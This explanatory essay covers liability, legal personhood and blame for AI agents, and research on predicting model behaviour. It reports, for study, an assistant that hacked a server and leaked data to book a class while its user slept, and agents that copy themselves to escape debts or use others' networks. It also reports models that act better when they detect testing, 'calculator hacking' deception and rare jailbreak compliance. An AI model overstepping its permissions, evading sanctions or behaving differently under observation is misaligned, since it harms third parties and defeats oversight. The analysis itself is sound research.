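Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, and because one driver's crash does not usually cause another's. AI agents may be harder to insure, because a hidden flaw in one widely used model could make thousands of agents fail in the same week, and the insurer would face all the claims at once. Rare harms are also hard to measure. A developer that runs 30,000 test tasks without an accident can be about 95% confident that the accident rate is below one in 10,000, provided the tests resemble real use. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, it would need 30 million tests without an accident, and it might have to start again when the model is updated.

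Strict liability still has some use when the accident rate is unknown. A firm that must pay for every accident has reason to find out how often accidents happen, whereas a firm liable only for negligence may be safer not knowing. Under strict liability, the firm also pays if it underestimates the rate. But it pays only after the harm, and some harms are large enough to bankrupt it. For those, a legislature that cannot estimate the rate may do better to require safeguards or prohibit the activity.

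### Compensation without blame

Matthias could accept all these rules and still hold that nobody deserves blame for the executive's wait, because strict liability can require the company to pay without finding that it did wrong. Such an order also does not satisfy the desire Danaher described to punish someone, although a victim with medical bills may care more about the money.

Setting the rules in advance helps with fairness. Matthias's complaint of injustice is a strong objection to condemning a manufacturer, but a weaker one to making it pay under a rule it knew about beforehand. The company could raise its price, buy insurance or stay out of the market, and if it went ahead it also kept the profits. A retrospective rule would be much harder to defend, because it would impose a liability that no one had mentioned when the company launched the product.

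Criminal punishment is different because a conviction condemns the defendant. Murphy has spoken of prison for executives, and participants in the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The senators' bill still requires proof of fault, either recklessness or a failure to take reasonable safeguards, so it would not punish people who did nothing wrong.

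Strict liability can also make an explanation less likely. A court that does not have to decide whether anyone was careless has less reason to ask what went wrong, and a company can pay quickly to keep the question from coming up. The EU's disclosure rules partly counter this, and so would a duty to explain like the one Kiener defends. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02 but did not require the airline to find out why its chatbot had got the policy wrong.

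## The view that AI agents should answer for themselves

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal relied on a screenshot of an Air Canada chatbot's answer when it ruled in Jake Moffatt's favour. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and nobody could question the chatbot itself. Some computer scientists want future systems to be able to explain themselves in such cases, and some lawyers want victims to be able to sue the systems.

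The view that AI agents should answer for themselves combines three claims. The first is that an agent can take part in accountability by explaining its own conduct and asking others to explain theirs. The second is that the law should treat an agent as a person for some purposes, so that it can own property and victims can sue it. The third is that an agent can deserve blame. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a delivery robot might give a full account of a collision without owning anything, and a company can owe money although nobody expects it to feel guilty.

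### Giving and demanding accounts

Cranefield and Oren defend only the claim about agents taking part in accountability. Most computer scientists who work on accountability treat software as something for people to monitor and explain. Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would need to give or demand an account itself, in an open system where agents belong to different organisations and have no agreed procedure. They organise their answer by the stages of a task.

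| Stage | What the agent would do | In the Davos negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Choose a plan it could defend later, such as one that keeps a log or follows recognised good practice | Plan to check with Heyneman before committing him to anything |
| During the task | Save the situation at each decision, the options, the reason for the choice and the result | Save the sponsorship offer, Heyneman's instructions and the reason for accepting |
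| After the task | Answer questions in suitable detail and adopt any remedy | Explain the acceptance and follow a new rule about commitments |

Whoever demands an account must also decide whether an inquiry is worth the effort and which remedy to choose. An AI agent could take this role too, for instance by asking a supplier's agent why a delivery failed.

Their fictional example is an earthquake relief operation with robots from several countries and one human operator. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, which should delay it by an hour. On the detour, a hazard missing from its map delays it by several more hours, and the wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse.

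The operator asks the supply robot why it did not take the direct route, and the rescue robot why it was in the way. Both have good answers. The operator then asks the supply robot why it did not request a mapping flight, and it cites a rule that allows requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour, sends the supplies on a large drone, and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can fly more often.

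The postponement is a mistake. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor discovers that the operator had not consulted a technician. From then on, operators have to consult one. The human in charge is therefore as answerable as the robots.

Nobody had foreseen the hazard, but the inquiry gave the operator a record of what the robot did, a justification to check against a rule, and a better plan for the next delivery. It did so without establishing that anybody deserved blame.

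However, the example makes justification look easier than it would be for current agents. The supply robot follows written rules, so it can cite one. A language model that accepts a sponsorship has no such rule to cite, and any explanation it generates afterwards may not give the real cause. The record is more reliable, because ordinary software can save each message and payment as it happens. The better plan may not work if it is only a new instruction, since Heyneman's agent already had instructions and went against them, and a spending cap in the payment software would work better.

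### What such agents would still need

Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda, not a working system. The first of their twelve topics is how good a performance has to be. A taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport owes no explanation for taking 25. If the trip takes 31, the passenger could demand one, but it would hardly be worth the effort unless the delay meant missing an expensive flight. An agent would have to weigh the effort against the benefits in the same way. Some of the benefits, such as preventing a repeat, go to other people and are hard to estimate.

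An unpredictable agent is hard to hold accountable because it could blame every failure on chance. Cranefield and Oren suggest judging it by best practice, as people judge a city's storm drains. A council that built its drains for the worst rain in 20 years can defend itself after the worst rain in 100 years if well-run cities elsewhere build to the same standard. This is sensible, but AI agents are too new to have much established practice to compare with.

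An agent's complete record may be too long for a human to read, and it may expose the private business of the agent's other clients. The agent therefore has to select and summarise, and it could leave out the most important parts. Researchers also need a protocol for questioning the agent, including "what if" questions about how it would have acted under a different rule.

Remedies can also do harm. University staff complain that each past failure adds another form to fill in, and agents that impose rules on one another could accumulate requirements much faster. In the relief operation, a drone crashes because its battery check ignored the cold. The drone probably came from a warm country. The operator makes every drone adopt a new check, though perhaps only those from warm countries needed it.

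Cranefield and Oren take a list of possible remedies from work on public services: correcting the failure, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and preventing the failure from happening again. A robot can deliver the supplies late and follow a new rule, but it cannot compensate the wounded because it owns nothing.

### Ships, rivers and companies

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is one of several recent works on whether AI systems should count as legal persons. It explains that most legal systems recognise human beings and a second group, mainly organisations, and says there is little doubt that a state could add AI systems. People disagree about whether doing so would be useful or right.

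Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that whether to treat an AI agent as a person should depend on whether doing so is useful. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an AI agent could have a duty to pay damages without having a right to vote. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. If only humans can be held responsible, there may be nobody to answer for that harm.

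They compare such an agent to a ship. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can have the ship sold to pay the claim.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the same law differently. They argue that suing a ship is a way to reach its absent owners, and that the judgment binds everyone with an interest in the ship without making the ship a person. Similarly, they argue that when a river becomes a legal person, as New Zealand's Whanganui River did in 2017, the legal person is really an organisation of people with duties towards the river.

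If they are right, the maritime example supports a narrower reform than personhood. A court could seize an agent's money, as it seizes a ship, while still treating the agent as property. If the owner died, the agent and its bank account would normally pass to the heirs, so an owner's death is also less of a problem than it seems. Agents with anonymous operators pose a harder problem.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes refusing to register ownerless agents. Every duty would belong to an existing legal person, and an agent with no clear owner could not obtain credentials. If an agent lost its owner later, its credentials would expire, and every service in the scheme would refuse it. An agent could still operate wherever nobody checks credentials, but it could avoid a register of AI persons by doing the same. Personhood is therefore useful mainly if society wants ownerless agents to keep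 working. Leibo and colleagues describe one such case, in which an AI that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute outlasts its owner.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish three forms of legal status.

| Status | Familiar example | Who holds the rights and duties | Can the state take the status away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A car or a dog | Owners, makers and users | There is nothing to take away |
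| Fictional person | A company | An entity that the law creates, with whatever rights suit public policy | Yes, for instance by dissolving it |
| Legal identity | A human being | The individual, including rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery | Only in very narrow circumstances |

They think that today's systems should remain legal objects. They tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems that closely resemble humans, partly because people may want to marry such machines or leave them money, and the law allows neither with an object. But they concede that treating AI systems as persons "does not obviously help close the responsibility gap". Legal identity could even make sanctions harder to impose, since a court could not simply order the deletion of a system with a right to life. The court might still be able to suspend the system, because going offline for a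 while may do it no lasting harm.

Governments have so far been reluctant to adopt this view. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for some robots. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the legal scholar Baeyaert points out that the EU has since dropped the idea. He proposes limited recognition in particular fields, with humans keeping final liability.

### What a sanction has to take away

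Suing an agent achieves little unless a court can take something from it. Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law, which let slave owners give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, for doing business on the owner's behalf. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent could similarly be required to hold registered capital or insurance.

The size of the fund matters. Suppose an agent can gain $g$ by doing something harmful, victims win their case with probability $p$, the damages are $D$, and the fund holds $A$. The threat of losing money outweighs the gain only if

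$$p \times \min(A, D) > g.$$

If an agent gains $600 from an act that causes $50,000 in damages, and half of all victims win their claims, a $1,000 fund is too small to deter the agent because its expected loss is only $500. Any fund above $1,200 is enough. But compensating a victim in full takes $50,000, so a fund large enough to deter the agent may still leave its victims with almost nothing.

The formula also assumes that the agent adjusts its behaviour to protect the fund. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends this assumption without supposing that AI systems feel fear or anything else. Its argument is that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a capable agent will avoid acts that put them at risk. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have also built an online simulation in which language models change their choices when the legal payoffs change.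 This is some evidence for the assumption, though an agent in the middle of a task would have to notice the legal risk for itself. The argument is weaker for an agent that exists for one evening to book a fitness class, because it has no use for money the next day.

An agent may also be able to escape a debt by cloning itself, obtaining new credentials and leaving the debt with the old copy, whereas a person cannot easily become someone else. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and do not mind who gets them, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty carries on. A court has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, but with thousands of copies, it would be hard for the court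 to tell which case applied.

Leibo and colleagues therefore want registers that record which agent created which, so that copies of a sanctioned agent start on probation. A registrar could also suspend an agent's registration. Banks and the companies that run the underlying models would then refuse to serve it, much as medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from outlaws. Unlike a fine, suspension stops the harm even if the agent does not respond to incentives, and it does not require personhood, since governments already order unsafe cars off the road.

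### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues combine these measures in what they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and a public register lists its owners. An agent acts for the A-corp by presenting a digital certificate, and it can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. The A-corp is bound by anything that carries its certificate. It cannot argue that a subordinate agent exceeded its authority, because the law does not recognise subordinate agents.

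Under Arbel and colleagues' scheme, investigators would not have to work out how many agents took part. They imagine a householder who asks an AI system to improve a slow internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and by then some of the agents no longer exist. Under the scheme, investigators would follow the certificates back to an A-corp and its owners.

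They expect the agents in charge to guard the certificate closely, because an agent with other goals could waste the A-corp's money or incur liabilities. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and disappear. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, so the law can influence them through fines. But competition rewards an A-corp for keeping its money, whether by obeying the law or by not getting caught, so the scheme still depends on victims and regulators detecting the harm.

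Arbel and colleagues argue against making only the humans liable by comparing AI agents to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They say it would be perverse if the law could punish Walmart but not the employee, who was in the best position to prevent the murders. The comparison is imperfect because the employee would go to prison, whereas the human owners of an A-corp would bear the financial loss from a fine. The fine would affect the agents only by limiting what they can do with the A-corp's money.

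### Whether a machine can deserve blame

A fine can work on an agent that understands nothing about right and wrong, but for blame, philosophers usually require control, knowledge, and an ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Toddlers lack this last ability, which is why people do not blame them. Some theories also require conscious intent. In his argument about autonomous weapons, Sparrow required the capacity to suffer from punishment.

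Most writers on responsibility gaps assume that current machines cannot be responsible for what they do, since there would be no gap if the machine itself could take the blame. The usual reasons are that nothing shows these systems consciously intend their actions, and that they cannot feel remorse or mind being punished.

It is harder to argue that AI agents cannot state moral reasons. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a commentary by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, describes an assistant told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data was down, so the agent hacked it and leaked other people's information. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that this was a serious step and that it would normally have asked her first, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. If a human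 had written this, it would be close to a confession. A sceptic can reply that the agent could produce these words without caring what they mean, and that they may not describe what caused the hack.

Courts have so far looked for the relevant state of mind in a human. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about software that traded cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, the court considered what the programmer had intended. The Business Times observes that this worked because the software followed its instructions exactly. If an agent improvises a break-in, a court may have no human intention to examine.

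Leibo and colleagues object to making consciousness a condition of responsibility. They say that people treat the mere possibility of consciousness as a reason to discuss rights for AI, but demand an impossible standard of proof before discussing its duties. They imagine an AI model of a dead person that carries out that person's will. They argue that it matters whether the model manages the estate faithfully and competently, but that its inner life makes no practical difference.

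This argument is persuasive about whether to appoint or remove the executor, but not about blame. If two human executors each lost half the estate, one through an honest mistake and the other by stealing it, a court might remove both, but only the thief would go to prison, and the family would probably never trust the thief again. Intent therefore makes a practical difference to how people respond, which is the test Leibo and colleagues apply. They could answer that a machine's intent is just a pattern in its behaviour, such as concealing transfers. Such a pattern might justify harsher sanctions, but it leaves open whether the machine *deserves* them.

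Anyone who thinks an AI system deserves blame should probably also give it a fair trial. Legal identity would then suit the system better than fictional personhood, because the state would be condemning it for what it is and did, and could not design its rights purely for convenience. The case for A-corps avoids this issue because it is based on incentives, not on what the system deserves.

### The firm behind the machine

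A company can benefit from a machine that answers for itself, because the company can tell victims to take their complaints to the machine. The standard example is Air Canada, which argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It argued this even though an employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" with Moffatt. The chatbot's answer was wrong, but it linked to a page with the correct policy.

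The description of Air Canada's chatbot as a "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was suggesting this "in effect". The Business Times, like many accounts of the case, attributes the phrase to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument would also have excused it for mistakes by its human staff. Rivers called the airline's position remarkable and rejected it. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

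This defence would have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal person. Human employees are legal persons, and their employers still answer for mistakes they make at work. Alexander and colleagues use this comparison, and one with parents and children, to argue that personhood for AI need not protect manufacturers and would give victims an additional party to sue.

Limited liability, under which owners can lose only what they have put into a company, is a more serious threat to victims. Suppose Air Canada had placed its chatbot in an A-corp with C$300. Moffatt's damages were C$650.88, before interest and fees, so a claim against the A-corp alone would have left C$350.88 unpaid. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as the starting point, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They add that courts could still hold owners liable if they gave the A-corp too little money or were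 negligent themselves. Given the tribunal's findings, Air Canada would still have had to pay.

The owner escapes liability when nobody was careless, which is most likely when the agent does something unforeseen. Arbel and colleagues reply that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing and may seem unfair. But owners still choose whether to use an agent at all and for how many tasks. An owner who pays for every accident has reason to keep the agent away from work where accidents are common, even if no precaution would prevent them.

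Arbel and colleagues write that agents should be liable "in addition to or instead of" the people behind them, two options with very different effects. They are also open to unlimited liability if experience supports it. A legislature could also require the agent's fund to pay first and the deployer to pay the rest. Moffatt would then have received C$300 from the chatbot's fund and C$350.88 from the airline, and could still have asked the airline why it had put the chatbot on its website without checking its answers.

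## How far the behaviour of AI models can be predicted

Asking an airline why it did not check its chatbot assumes that it would have learned something useful by checking. Matthias's argument works only if the behaviour of learning machines remains unpredictable however carefully their makers test them, because a maker who could have found out more by testing harder has a poor excuse. His opponents have to assume that the behaviour is predictable enough for someone to weigh the risk before switching the machine on.

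Both can be right if they have different kinds of prediction in mind. One observer might try to predict a single act, such as Heyneman's agent accepting a sponsorship tonight. Another might predict a rate, such as one unauthorised promise in every thousand negotiations. A third might rule an act out, by showing that the agent will never spend more than €100 whatever else it does. An observer can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a bank manager may not know how a new cashier will behave but still know that he will not empty the vault, because he has no key.

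In Matthias's example, the elevator company could not predict a single act of its system, which left an executive waiting. A firm that is strictly liable for harm needs to predict only how often such acts occur. An operating manual mostly lets users rule out certain behaviour, just as everyone knows that a candle will not explode.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If a model makes the same mistake every time, one good test will find it. If its mistakes change from run to run, tests can show how often it goes wrong but not what it will do next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

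$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose three agents estimate the cost of a job many times, and the right answer is always 10.

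| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The agent that always answers 14 is perfectly coherent, but its error is twice that of the agent that is sometimes right. Error-incoherence therefore indicates what kind of mistakes a model makes but not how many it makes.

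Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less coherent their failures became. Since this might have been because hard questions take longer, the team also compared long and short runs of the same question. The long runs were about as accurate but considerably less coherent. Length itself may not be the cause, since most of the models became slightly more coherent when given a larger budget for reasoning.

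Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent than the smaller ones, and perhaps less so.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the second agent in the table averaged four estimates, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. An agent can average estimates, but it cannot average actions such as accepting a sponsorship, and many of its actions are hard to undo.

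This study is some of the best evidence for Matthias's side. Agents do long tasks, and a developer who reruns a long task that failed may well get a different failure, or none. But the study is limited because it used tasks with a clear right answer, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. It also measured how much the results varied with only 30 runs per question, so it may still be possible to estimate how often failures happen even if nobody can predict each one.

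### Forecasting a single answer

A model's average score is little help in predicting whether it will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't distinguish between the easiest and hardest problems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of prediction that takes the question itself into account. Nature published the work, according to *ADeLe*, a Microsoft summary by some of the researchers.

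"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" sets out scales for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and 15 other models tried to answer them. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, even if it has more than enough ability for the question's other demands.

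To forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on that model's record. They then measured how often the program gave a better chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Questions to forecast | Pairs ranked correctly | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
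|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 81% | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from new collections of tests | 75% | 4 percentage points |

The program predicted how often a model would be right much better than whether it would get a particular question right. If the program gave each of a thousand questions a 70% chance, the model would get close to 700 of them right, but the program could not identify the 300 or so it would get wrong. The forecasts also became less accurate as the questions became less familiar, especially for models that reason at length before answering. Most of the questions came from exams and similar tests, so the results are limited evidence about agents. Forecasting that a model will fail also doesn't predict what it will do instead, which matters a great deal if the model is an agent that controls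 a bank account.

A model's reasoning on one run also contains information about what it would do on another. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained programs to read a single run and forecast whether the model would give the same answer again and which parts of the question would change the answer if removed. To get training data, they ran each question ten times, and ten more times with each part missing. They built each program from a copy of the model it had to forecast.

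For a small Qwen model, the forecaster's ranking of how repeatable the answers were had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far larger, scored 0.22 and 0.27 after reading the same reasoning. The forecaster's advantage was smaller in predicting which parts mattered, where it scored 0.65 against their 0.42 and 0.52.

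A deployer could use such a forecaster to send unreliable answers to a human before anyone acts on them. For now, the deployer would need to train the forecaster on the intended kind of work. When Levy and colleagues tested forecasters for another small model on an unfamiliar type of problem, the correlation for repeatability was between 0.01 and 0.24. Further training on the new problems raised it to between 0.19 and 0.54.

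### Many choices from one belief

The most capable models are quite regular in at least one respect. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict many of a model's choices. They used 500 cases in each of three fields. The model judged whether a patient might have kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

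For each case, the model answered three questions about how likely something was and made 13 decisions, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's degree of belief from the three answers, then used it to predict the decisions. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 33%, and a bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking if the chance is above 20%. A model that puts the chance at 25% should therefore refuse the first bet and accept the second.

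Smolin and Wilder also predicted in the other direction, from decisions to stated likelihoods. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions also changed more when they described the same choice as a bet instead of a medical or strategic threshold. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive value, so an observer hardly needed the statistics.

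This is compatible with the results on incoherence, because a model can bet in line with its own estimate every time and still arrive at different estimates on different runs. Smolin and Wilder found signs of this in the two models they checked. When a model reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in its stated probability depended on which line of reasoning it produced. An observer who has seen the reasoning can therefore predict the decision better than one who knows only the model and the case. All of these decisions were also one-off, whereas in a long negotiation an early mistake could affect everything after it.

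### What past behaviour can rule out

People often trust an agent in a new job because it did well in an old one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, works out when this inference is safe. It considers an observer who has watched an agent in a familiar setting and wants to predict what it will do in a new one. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can prove that it will not make at least one of the available choices, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

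An observer may be unable to rule anything out, even if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent always picks the option it expects to work best. This holds even if the agent is right about what each option does in the familiar setting.

Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
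|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Level 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Level 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Level 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | Level 0 | Fails | Fails |

Treatment B works for three types of patient and treatment A for two, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen how either treatment works at level 1 for types 2, 3 and 5, so the AI could predict almost any result for them.

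It might believe that A would work for all three and B for none. It would then expect A to help four types and B to help two, and would switch to A. Or it might believe the reverse, expect B to help all five types and A only one, and stay with B. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out A only if B's known lead at level 1 is larger than the share of patients whom nobody has seen at that level:

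$$P(\text{level 1 and B works}) - P(\text{level 1 and A works}) > 1 - P(\text{level 1})$$

The lead here is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the unseen share is 0.6, so the test fails. The test is easier to pass when the new setting resembles something common in the old one. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that something has changed, but nothing specifies how, the observer can never rule out any choice. An open setting comes close to this case, because no one can list in advance everything that will be different there.

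*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model that predicted some facts in a dataset well often did not predict another fact in the same dataset well. A deployer who checks that a model can estimate people's incomes from a survey probably cannot assume that it can also estimate their health from it.

The theorem supports Matthias less than it may seem to. It concerns what an observer can prove, and a doctor might still reasonably bet that the AI will keep prescribing B. It also applies only to people who are limited to watching the agent in the old setting, whereas a developer can describe a patient who takes the second drug and see what the AI prescribes. A diligent developer can therefore avoid the problem whenever somebody can think of the new situation and reproduce it in a test, but not when no one has thought of it. For unforeseen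 situations, a limit outside the model is more reliable. For example, a payment system that blocks transfers above €100 works the same way however the agent behaves.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs an agent on 10,000 test tasks and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000:

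$$(1 - 0.0003)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. It may be far lower, or even zero. But if customers give the agent 10 million tasks, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 3,000 failures, and the failure-free test does not rule that out.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer used 100 different tasks and ran each one 100 times, and failures depend mainly on the task, then the test covered only 100 situations. The upper limit would be about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. Finally, the calculation assumes that the model, its tools and the people using it stay much the same after the test.

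Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that test tasks resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real use.

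Some failures are too rare to find by direct testing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A developer who simulated a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of not seeing it.

### Estimating rates before release

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. They took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader counted various kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They used these counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release, then checked the forecast by running the same count on real traffic.

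The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual figure could plausibly be between 2 and 50. Forecasts this rough can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they are not accurate enough to set an insurance premium precisely.

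One forecast for GPT-5.4 was much worse, that of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, and calculated that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched exactly. This suggests better engineering could fix much of the problem.

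For GPT-5.4, the simulation was roughly as accurate overall as a much simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler method did well because many of the rates barely changed. The simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it gave the better forecast for eight.

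Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions affect other systems. Testing an unreleased agent on real email accounts could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had past records and a copy of the relevant code, GPT-5.4 could not reliably tell the simulated runs from real ones. However, these were coding tasks done by OpenAI's own staff, and strangers negotiating by text message may be harder to imitate.

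*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict failures too rare to show up in a simulation. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would comply with each request in a test set, then looked at how the highest probability rose as the set grew.

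Researchers found that the success rate of the riskiest request rises in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. These probabilities are $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in ten. The developer can therefore predict the danger even though every request in the small test failed.

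Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it would not account for a user who invents a new kind of trick. It also relies on the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast inaccurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to estimate the probability for each request, which could make such forecasts more accurate.

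A developer who knows how often a rare failure happens still needs examples to know what it will look like. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), a set of tests, compares methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple one of running the model until the behaviour turns up, collecting the cases and training a copy of the model to produce more. This simple method takes a very large number of runs when the behaviour almost never turns up.

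### Who can make these predictions

Developers are best placed to predict a model's behaviour because they have the model, the records of how people use it and the money to run it millions of times. Outsiders can make some of the same predictions. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. An independent auditor could therefore roughly check a chatbot without the company's private data. It is unknown whether public data would work as well for agents.

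Users can predict much less. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read a chatbot's instructions and tried to predict how it would behave. They did badly, and seeing its replies made their predictions worse. They improved when the researchers showed them measurements of activity inside the model, which ordinary products do not display. Schuff and colleagues' study suggested that people may also not notice how poor their predictions are.

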